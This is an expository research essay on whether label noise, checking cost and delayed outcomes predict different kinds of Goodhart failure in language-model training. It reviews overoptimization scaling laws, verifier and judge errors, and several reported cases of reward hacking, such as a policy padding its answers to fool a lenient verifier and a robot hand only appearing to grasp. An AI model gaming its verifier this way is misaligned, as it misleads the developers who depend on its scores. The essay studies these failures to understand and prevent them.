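# Do Label Noise, Checking Cost and Delayed Outcomes Predict Different Kinds of Goodhart Failure?

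## Three ways a task is hard to verify and three ways a measure fails

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimizes it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about British monetary policy in 1975. It matters in machine learning because developers train language models by rewarding high scores, and the score is rarely exactly what they want. Rewarding the score may do little harm when anyone can recognize a good answer, but on many tasks good answers are harder to recognize.

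A task may be hard to verify because judges disagree, because checking an answer takes a lot of effort, or because the true outcome arrives late. The hypothesis is that each difficulty predicts a different kind of Goodhart failure. Disagreement should lead to regressional loss, where the true goal improves by less than the score. Effortful checking should lead to adversarial exploitation, where the model learns to produce bad answers that the checker accepts. Late outcomes should lead to extremal divergence, where training moves the model into a region where a high score no longer goes with a good result. If this is right, a developer could inspect a task before training to learn which failure to prepare for.

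### Grading medical advice

Medical advice has all three difficulties. HealthBench, a large test set for medical AI, includes physicians' verdicts on whether a model's answer meets a written criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts on 29,511 cases, most of which had only two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts, so a few unusually harsh or lenient doctors do not explain the disagreement.

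Checking is also slow and requires highly paid people. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied how to grade model-written summaries of patient records. A clinician took about ten minutes to grade each summary, while a language model took 22 seconds and cost about five cents.

A clinical tool can do well on expert ratings without a detectable effect on patients' health. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), physician raters counted 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians used a tool based on a language model. A later trial of the tool, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes. In that trial, 103 clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics used an electronic record system with or without the tool, and experts judged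 whether treatment of their 9,691 patients had failed within 14 days. ReachMD, a medical news outlet, reported better documentation and treatment planning with the tool, but no significant difference in treatment failure (2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without). The ratings could still be right, because treatment failure was so rare that a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and the effects of much medical advice take years to appear.

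### Measuring disagreement, cost and delay

Label noise is error that varies independently from one judge or judgment to the next. Raw agreement is a poor measure of it because judges can agree by chance. Two judges who each approve 80% of answers at random will agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. Fleiss's version handles more than two judges. When Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort HealthBench's criteria into types, observed agreement was 0.80 and expected agreement was 0.65, so kappa was only about 0.43.

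For graded scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, five clinicians rated answers to patients' questions. The correlation was 0.109 for a single rating and 0.379 for the mean of five. The higher figure follows from the lower one, r, by the formula 5r / (1 + 4r), which assumes that the clinicians' errors are independent and so partly cancel when averaged. If all five overrate a confident tone, averaging doesn't remove the error, and their agreement goes up. An agreement coefficient therefore measures label noise but can't detect shared error.

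Checking cost is the time, money or expertise needed to establish whether one output is good. A checking cost means little unless the standard of "good" stays fixed. Clinicians would need about 16,700 hours to check 100,000 summaries at ten minutes each, while the model judge could score them all for $5,000, at five cents each. In the study by Croxford and colleagues, the judge's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the clinicians' scores. A developer who uses the judge is relying on a proxy for the clinicians' verdicts, so the cost of checking the task itself hasn't fallen.

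Resolution delay is the time between an output and the outcome that shows whether it was good. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls this feedback latency, which ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment. In its model, the cost of verifying equals the expert's wage times the latency, divided by the expert's experience. The model includes latency because whoever signs off on an output remains liable until the outcome is known. This makes delay one more expense, so the hypothesis would have two links instead of three unless waiting does some damage that expensive checking does not.

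### Wei's five properties and the verifier's law

The best-known account of what makes a task verifiable is *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei. It lists five properties, which correspond only roughly to the three difficulties.

| Wei's property | What it requires | Difficulty when it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees which solutions are good | Label noise |
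| Fast to verify | A check takes a few seconds | Checking cost or resolution delay |
| Scalable to verify | Many checks can run at the same time | Checking cost |
| Low noise | The check tracks solution quality closely | Label noise or shared error |
| Continuous reward | Solutions to one problem are easy to rank | None of the three |

The lists differ on speed. Wei observes that fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and that a new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli") would take years to verify. Checking the essay takes labour, while checking the diet mostly takes waiting, which more researchers would not shorten. Wei's "low noise" is also broader than label noise, because a check can track quality badly even when all the judges agree.

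Wei derives the "verifier's law" from these properties: the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The law predicts how readily a model learns, but not what goes wrong when someone trains on a poor check. Two tasks that are equally unverifiable by Wei's list could still fail in quite different ways. Other lists, including *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, group such tasks differently.

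### How training optimizes a score

The policy is the model being trained, and it can be thought of as a probability distribution over outputs. A verifier scores these outputs. The verifier may be a person, a test suite, a judge model or a reward model, which is a network trained on a sample of human judgments to predict how people would judge an output. The score is the proxy, M. The true goal, G, is what the designer wants, and experiments use a trusted "gold" score in its place.

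The simplest way to optimize a proxy is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a model that browsed the web to answer questions, the best of 64 samples beat a version trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself by repeatedly generating outputs, scoring them with the verifier, and making the high-scoring ones more probable. This matters for Goodhart failures because many rounds of reinforcement can turn a one-in-a-thousand trick into the model's usual answer, whereas best-of-n can pick only from what the original policy already produces.

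To compare the two methods, researchers measure how far the optimized policy π has moved from the initial policy π₀. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over outputs drawn from π and is zero when the two policies are the same. For best-of-n, the divergence is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, so 64 samples give about 3.17. The optimization distance, d, is the square root of the divergence, or about 1.8 in this example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) plots performance on the true goal against d.

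### The four Goodhart effects

Scott Garrabrant proposed in 2017 that proxies fail in at least four ways. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) gave a simple model of each in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

Regressional Goodhart has the simplest model, M = G + noise, where M is the measure and G is the goal. An answer with a very high M probably has both a high G and favourable noise, so its expected true value is lower than its score. For example, if G and the noise both follow bell curves around zero with equal variance, an answer that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. A higher score still means a better answer on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) ranks this as the easiest form to beat, because a Bayesian estimate removes much of the problem by pulling noisy scores back towards typical values.

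Extremal Goodhart has two versions. Under model insufficiency, the proxy relies on a simplified relation that is roughly right where people collected their data and wrong further out. Manheim and Garrabrant write M = G(s) + G′(s), where s is a state of the world and G′ can be read as the error of the simplification. Suppose medical answers improve with detail up to a page and then get worse, and a reward model has been trained only on short ones. It will have learned that longer is better, so optimizing against it will produce fifteen-page answers. More judgments of short answers would not fix this. Under a change of regime, the relation itself changes at some threshold a, so that G = M + x up to a and G = M + y above it. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's limit. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal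 Goodhart to extrapolation, and treats the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on the proxy and the action does not affect the goal. The clearest case is metric manipulation, in which the regulator (Manheim and Garrabrant's word for whoever is optimizing) sets the metric M directly. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by changing them, without teaching the students anything.

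Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party, an agent whose goal differs from the regulator's. In adversarial misalignment, the agent knows which metric the regulator will select on and selects first. The regulator's metric is M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the regulator's goal, and the agent picks states in which G_A · X is large, with G_A being its own goal. When the regulator later selects for high M_R, it favours high X, and among the states the agent has picked, those with high X also tend to serve the agent's goal. In a cobra effect, the regulator creates an incentive by adding the metric to the agent's goal, so that G_A becomes G_A + M_R, and the agent finds ways to raise M_R that the regulator had not considered. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

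Reinforcement learning looks more like the cobra story than like misalignment, since the developer supplies the incentive and the policy needs no prior aim of its own. Gao, Schulman and Hilton reserve "adversarial" for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy, and they expected no such manipulation in their data because their models were too weak. Linking checking cost to exploitation requires a broader definition than theirs, because a policy can find a checker's mistakes by trial and error alone. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* notes that the adversarial type is defined by agents and the others more or less by statistics, so it is hard to show that the types exclude one another. For example, a policy that pads its answers to score higher with a judge model could fall under three of the four types.

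The hypothesis does not pair any of the three difficulties with causal Goodhart. Causal Goodhart could be treated as part of the regressional kind, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton do. In their example, informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better. They would expect the resulting curves to resemble regressional ones. This complicates the link between label noise and regressional loss, because a curve of that shape could come from a reward model that learned the wrong feature from judges who agreed perfectly.

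### Published work on the three links

As of December 2026, no published work appears to state all three links together or test them in one experiment, but parts of the idea have been published. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats subjective disagreement as noise in the reward and includes a proposition that no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate where such disagreement remains. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* links unaffordable checking to what it calls "Goodhart's Collapse", in which an agent exploits the gap between metric and reality. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, has a table that forecasts the risk of gaming by domain, low for exact-match mathematics and high for search behaviour. The table does not distinguish types of Goodhart failure.

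Whether the policy can exploit a verifier's errors is a rival predictor with more evidence behind it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the outcome of training depends mainly on this. Random errors mostly slow learning, but wrong acceptances that the policy can learn to trigger may cause a plateau or a collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at the start. Checking cost does not closely track the difference between random and exploitable errors. One mathematics checker in the survey accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, although comparing two whole numbers takes almost no computation.

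*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a joint test. The team trained a four-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions of authorization policies, which are rules that allow or block a request. Each policy has only 124,416 possible inputs, so a program can compute exactly which features of a request drove a decision, and the true reward is known for every output. The team then trained the model for 150 steps against each of seven degraded verifiers. True reward began at 0.731. Where the table shows two figures for one setting, they come from separate runs.

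| Verifier | True reward after training |
|---|---|
| Exact (control) | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Random noise at 5% | 0.821 |
| Random noise at 15% | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Random noise at 30% | 0.641 |
| Rewards any sufficient set of reasons | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Rewards recall of the true reasons only | 0.692 |
| Checks the decision, ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Confuses related features | 0.844 and 0.806 |
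| Lacks one rule of the policy ("stale") | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Language model as judge | 0.865 |

The verifier that rewarded any sufficient set of reasons did not penalize extra ones, and the policy learned to pad its answers with them. In one late example, it cited eight features when three determined the decision. In the first of the two runs, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while true reward fell to 0.667, which is exploitation by any reasonable definition. The noise results fit the hypothesis less well. Arunkumar and colleagues describe noise as diluting the signal, but at noise rates of 15% and above the model ended worse than it began, which M = G + noise does not predict by itself. The noise affected each of ten features separately, so a 15% rate corrupted about 80% of outputs.

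The experiment varied the errors in seven verifiers, for example by leaving out a rule, but it did not reproduce the reasons a real verifier might make them, such as expensive checks or delayed outcomes. An audit before training predicted the damage by measuring how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to overrate or underrate them. Per unit of this error, overrating did 2.3 times as much harm as underrating in the original runs and 3.2 times as much in a replication. The replication's interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5, so the direction is more certain than the size. The audit requires a trusted score for comparison, which a program could supply for authorization rules but nobody can yet supply for most medical advice.

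## How overoptimization curves have been divided into regressional and extremal loss

For open-ended tasks, no program can compute the true reward, so researchers often simulate it. They use a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, train smaller reward models on its labels, and track both scores as they optimize against a small one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used this method in the first attempt to identify Goodhart effects from measured curves. It attributes one coefficient of each curve to regressional Goodhart and the other mostly to extremal Goodhart. If the attribution holds, a developer could distinguish the two kinds of loss using only a curve.

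### The gold reward model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton generated pairs of answers to ordinary written instructions, scored them with the 6-billion-parameter gold model, and always marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, both by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning.

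The gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge" (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48). Out of 100, it was a remark about tornadoes (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). Out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which had a higher gold score than "A sponge". Single questions are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

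### Two laws and their peaks

Let R be the gain in gold reward over the initial policy and d the optimization distance. The curves fit two formulas:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and can change with the reward model. In both formulas, αd is a linear gain and the β term is a loss that eventually exceeds it. The loss grows as d² under best-of-n and more slowly, as d log d, under reinforcement learning.

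The best-of-n law extrapolated well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose its form from runs with up to 1,000 samples, where the KL divergence is about 6, and only then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 samples, where it is about 10. The law for reinforcement learning cannot hold near d = 0, because its slope there is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) made the slope finite but the extrapolation substantially worse. Using a power law instead required a third coefficient.

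Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. (The value α/2β is the distance at which the maximum occurs, although one caption in the paper gives it as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is β times that distance.

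Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.2 under best-of-n. The gain peaks at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples to reach. There, the steady term contributes 2.5 and the loss subtracts 1.25, leaving a gain of 1.25. With 60,000 samples, d is about 3.16 and the gain is 1.16. A developer who draws 43 times as many samples therefore gets slightly worse answers.

KL distances are not comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. The two methods' curves look more alike when plotted against the proxy score.

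### Reading α and β as Goodhart effects

In the regressional model, independent, normally distributed noise never makes the gold score fall. The measured gold score did fall, so this kind of noise can't fully explain it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore split the loss in two. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and they interpret the amount by which α falls below the proxy's slope as regressional loss. They interpret the β term as mostly extremal loss, because optimization moves the policy away from the answers the reward model was trained on. In the example above, suppose the proxy score rises by 1.4 per unit of distance. At the peak, the proxy score has risen by 3.5 and the gold score by 1.25. Under this interpretation, 1.0 of the 2.25 difference is regressional loss and the other 1.25 is mostly extremal.

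The split includes causal Goodhart in the regressional kind and leaves out adversarial Goodhart, which was assumed to be absent. Under the broader definition of adversarial Goodhart, part of the β term could reflect exploitation.

The best support for this reading is that β fell smoothly as the reward models grew, which would make sense if larger models judge unfamiliar answers better. The experiments varied the size of the reward model, the number of comparisons, the size of the policy and the penalty on divergence. The reading remains an interpretation because no experiment varied noise while holding the range of training answers fixed, or varied that range while holding noise fixed.

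The arithmetic of the split is also shaky. The proxy scores were not quite linear in d, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no satisfactory formula for them, so the slope that α is supposed to fall short of is uncertain. Under reinforcement learning, though not under best-of-n, the split also depends on the unit of divergence. Measuring divergence in bits instead of nats multiplies every d by 1.2, and because log(1.2d) equals log 1.2 + log d, part of the β term moves into α. The curve stays the same, but a loss of about 0.18βd (with d in the original units) is reclassified from regressional to extremal.

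These labels had no noise, because the answer with the higher gold score was always marked as preferred. Label noise therefore cannot explain the fall in gold reward or the shortfall in α. Both must come from what the reward models failed to learn.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the other two links. Every label took the same small amount of computation and arrived immediately, so neither checking cost nor delay varied. The closest variable to checking cost is the number of comparisons, since a developer will collect fewer when checking takes more effort. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, and beyond that more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. If checking cost acts through the amount of data, a higher cost would lower the whole gold-score curve and make it start falling earlier, which is different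 from giving the policy a checker whose errors it can exploit.

### Adding noise to the labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) came closer to varying noise by itself in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They rebuilt the experiment with open models, using a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of up to 1.3 billion, and trained the proxies on two versions of the labels, one clean and one with 25% of the labels wrong. Single reward models overoptimized in both cases, which confirms that the fall can happen without label noise.

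Noise may still have contributed to it. The team also optimized the average score of five reward models. Under best-of-n, this led to overoptimization with noisy labels but not with clean ones. Averaging usually cancels independent errors, but all five models had learned from the same labels, including the wrong ones, and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. Taking the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed, prevented overoptimization under best-of-n even with noisy labels.

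### What fresh labels should change

If the fall comes from unfamiliar answers, labelling those answers should postpone it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton worked out by how much for reinforcement learning. Suppose that a developer divides a total distance d into k rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. Each round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

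R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Fresh labels therefore add βd log k and do not change the α term. They should reduce extremal loss but not regressional loss, which distinguishes the two. The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. It predicts that the peak moves out to k times the original distance and rises to k times the original gain. This is very optimistic and cannot continue for large k, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton expected the law to fail once the rounds became too short.

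Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small open models, collecting new comparisons on 1,000 instructions each time. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In later rounds it stayed positive at such distances, provided that training restarted from the initial policy, even when each new reward model was trained on only the latest comparisons. Those reward models had the same number of comparisons as the first, so the improvement must have come from which answers the labels covered. This is good evidence that the fall was extremal, though this arrangement had only four random seeds.

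The size of the benefit did not match the formula. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The formula also describes a policy that continues from where the last round ended, but this setup did worst, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This isn't an entirely fair test of the formula, because Wolf and colleagues let each round run past its peak, whereas short rounds would stop earlier. Still, a policy that has already overoptimized can be hard to repair with better labels.

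### Later curves and rival explanations

Similar curves appear even without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the policy so that preferred answers become more probable relative to rejected ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. As they allowed more divergence from the starting model, this rate rose and then fell. When they allowed a lot of divergence, most runs did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse.

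The reinforcement learning law fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, had a similar error. Curves like these are not enough to choose between the two formulas, let alone to establish what each coefficient means. *RePO* (2025) reports another good fit of the reinforcement learning law for a related method on two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, again using GPT-4 win rates in place of a gold reward.

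Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall to training data that don't fully determine the policy. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, where one judge prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has rated the third. DPO only compares the rated answers with each other, so a policy that always gives the third answer satisfies its objective as well as one that splits its probability evenly between the first two. Always giving an unrated answer is an extremal failure, but in this example disagreement between judges made it possible. Label noise is therefore not linked to regressional loss as exclusively as the hypothesis requires.

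The amount of data also needs its own place in the account. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule for the best achievable gain. They modelled answers as independent draws from a bell curve, with comparisons revealing something about only some of them. The gain can then be at most

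σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true rewards, and p the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. While K is the smaller quantity, the limit grows in proportion to d, like the early part of the measured curves. After that, only more comparisons can raise it.

They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and √log M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that range. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well. The same form held after random noise had changed 33.6% of the labels, although the fit was looser (an R² of about 0.95 instead of 0.99).

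The model also helps explain what can make the gold score fall. Its ideal proxy gives every answer its expected reward given the labels, so unlabelled answers get the average. The expected gold and proxy scores are then equal, so further optimization can stop raising the expected gold score but cannot lower it. Scarce or noisy labels alone therefore do not cause a fall in this model. A fall requires a proxy that gives its estimates more weight than the labels justify, as a reward model does when it extrapolates a trend to unfamiliar answers.

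Loss that looks extremal on a curve can begin with random error rather than extrapolation. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) derives overoptimization in a tabular setting, where each answer has its own estimated reward and the model does not generalize between answers. With finite data and no limit on divergence, the optimizer picks the answer with the highest estimate, which may rank first because of a few lucky comparisons. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that heavy-tailed errors, which give rare outputs enormous undeserved scores, can also erase the gain from optimization.

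A more general result supports this. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, argue that as n grows, the true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. This allows four patterns: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and steady decline. They state the theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. If answers near the top 1% by proxy score were good, those near the top 0.01% bad and those near the top 0.0001% good again, the true reward would be high for 100 samples, low for 10,000 and high for a million. The result holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. In that case, a rise and then a fall in true reward shows only that quality peaks somewhere below the highest proxy scores, not why it does.

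The newest experiment challenges Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges and a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. When the training judge reasoned before its verdict, the two smallest policies peaked at about step 460, near the end of the run. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. Larger policies may have begun exploiting the judge's weaknesses sooner, or they may simply have moved further per step. The surviving divergence records are too heavily processed to tell which. With judges that gave a verdict without reasoning, larger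 policies did better and showed no such early decline.

Accuracy on a fixed test set did not predict which judge would train the best policy. Training against a judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than training against a later version with 82.3%. The gold scores may also be unreliable. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated policy began with the same line. A learned gold model can miss flaws, particularly when it belongs to the same model family as the judges, as it did here. If the policy exploits an error that the gold model shares with the proxy, both curves rise.

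### The sign each effect should leave

Several causes can bend a curve in the same way, so a useful test has to include an intervention and examine the outputs as well as the curve.

| Effect | Gold reward as optimization continues | Fresh labels on current outputs | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Keeps rising, but more slowly than the proxy | Leave the slope about the same | Averaging independent judgments narrows the gap |
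| Extremal | Rises, then turns | Postpone the turn | Errors gather in outputs unlike the labelled ones |
| Adversarial | May slow, level off or fall | Help only if the labels expose the trick | Bad outputs that the verifier accepts become more common and repeat the same error |

Exploitation is the hardest to recognize from a curve because it has no distinctive shape. It is identified by a growing share of accepted outputs that a trusted check would reject, together with evidence that the policy has learned to produce them. In the authorization experiment, the scores of the policy that padded its answers could easily be mistaken for extremal loss, and the padding was visible only in the answers themselves. New verdicts from the same verifier would not have helped, because its rule allowed padding from the start.

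## Why label noise should cause regressional loss, and when it does not

Of the three links, the one between label noise and regressional loss comes closest to a formula. The argument has three premises: disagreement between judges measures the noise in their judgments, that noise enters the score a developer optimizes, and choosing answers by a noisy score favours answers whose noise happened to be positive. If all three hold, the true goal rises by a fixed fraction of the rise in the score, and a developer can estimate that fraction before training by having two judges score the same answers.

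### How agreement could forecast the loss

Let X be the true value of an answer, and suppose that a judge gives it the score X + Z, where Z is noise that averages zero and is independent of X. If X and Z are both normally distributed, the expected true value rises in a straight line with the score. The slope of that line is the covariance of X with the score, divided by the variance of the score. Since Z is independent of X, the covariance is simply Var(X), and the variance of the score is Var(X) + Var(Z). The slope is therefore

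Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* proves this for normal noise and shows that, when X is normal, it holds approximately for any noise within a narrow enough range. The paper uses the formula to interpret its α coefficient. If Var(X) = 1 and Var(Z) = 0.25, the slope is 0.8. Selection that raises the average score by 3 then raises the average true value by 2.4, and the other 0.6 comes from noise.

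Suppose a second judge scores the same answers with independent noise of the same size. The two scores have only X in common, so their covariance is Var(X), and each has variance Var(X) + Var(Z). Their correlation therefore equals the slope. If these assumptions held for the five clinicians who rated answers about connective tissue diseases, their intraclass correlations would imply that a developer who selected answers by one clinician's rating would keep about 11% of the apparent gain. Selecting by the mean of all five ratings would keep about 38%.

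The true value keeps rising as selection becomes stricter, but its correlation with one judge's score falls among the selected answers, which can make this modest loss look like something worse. A formula that El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) give in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* implies that the correlation across all answers is the square root of the slope, or 0.89 in the example. Among the top 1% by score it is only about 0.53, because those answers have similar scores and noise makes up more of the differences between them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this correlation approaches zero as selection becomes stricter, though very slowly.

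The forecast also requires noise that is unrelated to the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this requirement for normal variables. If c is the covariance between the true value and the error, the slope becomes

(Var(X) + c) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2c).

Judges who avoid the ends of a scale overrate poor answers and underrate good ones, which makes c negative. With c = −0.2, the slope in the example rises from 0.8 to 0.94. Yes-or-no verdicts also make c negative, because a judge can only err downwards on a good answer and upwards on a bad one. Suppose that half of all answers are good and that each judge is independently right 90% of the time. Two judges' verdicts then correlate at 0.64, but an approved answer has a 90% chance of being good and a rejected one has a 10% chance, so the slope is 0.8. Estimating the slope from the judges'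 agreement would therefore overstate the loss.

### Errors that judges share

Measuring how well judges agree does not detect an error they all share, and the resulting loss can be large. Suppose that all judges also make the same error B on a given answer, so that judge i gives the score X + B + Zᵢ. With Var(X) = Var(B) = 1 and Var(Z) = 0.25, two judges' scores correlate at 2/2.25, or 0.89, because B increases their agreement as much as X does. The slope of true value on score is only 1/2.25, or 0.44. A developer who used the correlation as the slope would expect a score gain of 3 to bring 2.67 in true value, but would get 1.33.

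Some shared errors do no harm because they don't change how the answers rank. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates errors that apply equally to every answer to a prompt from errors that depend on the answer. Clinicians who overrate all advice about headaches equally can still pick the best advice, but they may not if they overrate confident advice.

This distinction also affects how a developer should measure agreement. Training compares answers to the same prompt, while agreement studies often pool answers to many prompts. Suppose true quality has variance 1 between prompts and 0.25 within each prompt, and the noise in each judge's scores has variance 0.25. Judges' scores will correlate at 0.83 across all prompts, but the slope for choosing between answers to one prompt is 0.5. High pooled agreement can therefore mislead a developer about the slope within a prompt,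 even when judges share no errors.

Shared errors are common among AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority verdict of 100 people counted as the correct answer for each of the 1,000 items. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges, or 2.2 for this panel. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

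People did better, and Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. That estimate is probably too high, because the same people's majority verdict defined the correct answer, so a mistake that most of them made would count as correct. Human judges can share mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* cites the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Evaluators who watched the same footage could easily have agreed that it had succeeded.

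More accurate judges can still make many of the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with known preferences. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Ten weaker judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 on a larger set of pairs. A developer who switches to stronger judges may therefore see less disagreement while the judges have more of their remaining errors in common. Finding those shared errors requires a sample of answers with trusted labels.

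### What remains after averaging

Label noise enters the score directly when a person or model makes a new judgment of each answer, as in best-of-n sampling with human ratings. But a reward model always gives the same answer the same score, so it does not reproduce any one judge's noise.

Suppose that people prefer the longer of two answers in 70% of comparisons, and that 25% of the labels are then flipped at random. The longer answer now wins 60% of the time (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25). Its margin over an even split has halved, but it is still the preferred answer, and with 10,000 comparisons the standard error is only half a percentage point. In general, flipping a share p of the labels multiplies the margin by 1 − 2p, so the direction of the preference stays the same at any random error rate below 50%. However, at a 25% error rate, a developer needs between four and five times as many comparisons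 to measure the margin with the same relative precision.

Label noise in a reward model therefore acts much like a shortage of labels. Consistent with this, Aouad and colleagues found that the peak gain followed the same rule after random noise changed a third of the labels.

The error that remains after averaging depends on features of the output. If only a few of the labelled answers contained bullet points, and a few mistaken labels happened to favour them, the reward model may overrate every answer with bullet points. The random noise has then produced a fixed error that the policy can learn to reproduce. We cannot tell how large this error is from disagreement between the original judges alone, because its size also depends on how many labels covered the feature. We also cannot tell from that disagreement which type of failure will follow, since a fixed error can lead to exploitation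 or to a fall in the true goal.

Averaging the scores of several judges has a similar limit. With k judges, it reduces the noise variance to Var(Z)/k but leaves the shared error B. In the example above, using 100 judges instead of one raises the slope only from 0.44 to 0.50. Two such panels would correlate at 0.999 even though half of the apparent gain would be false.

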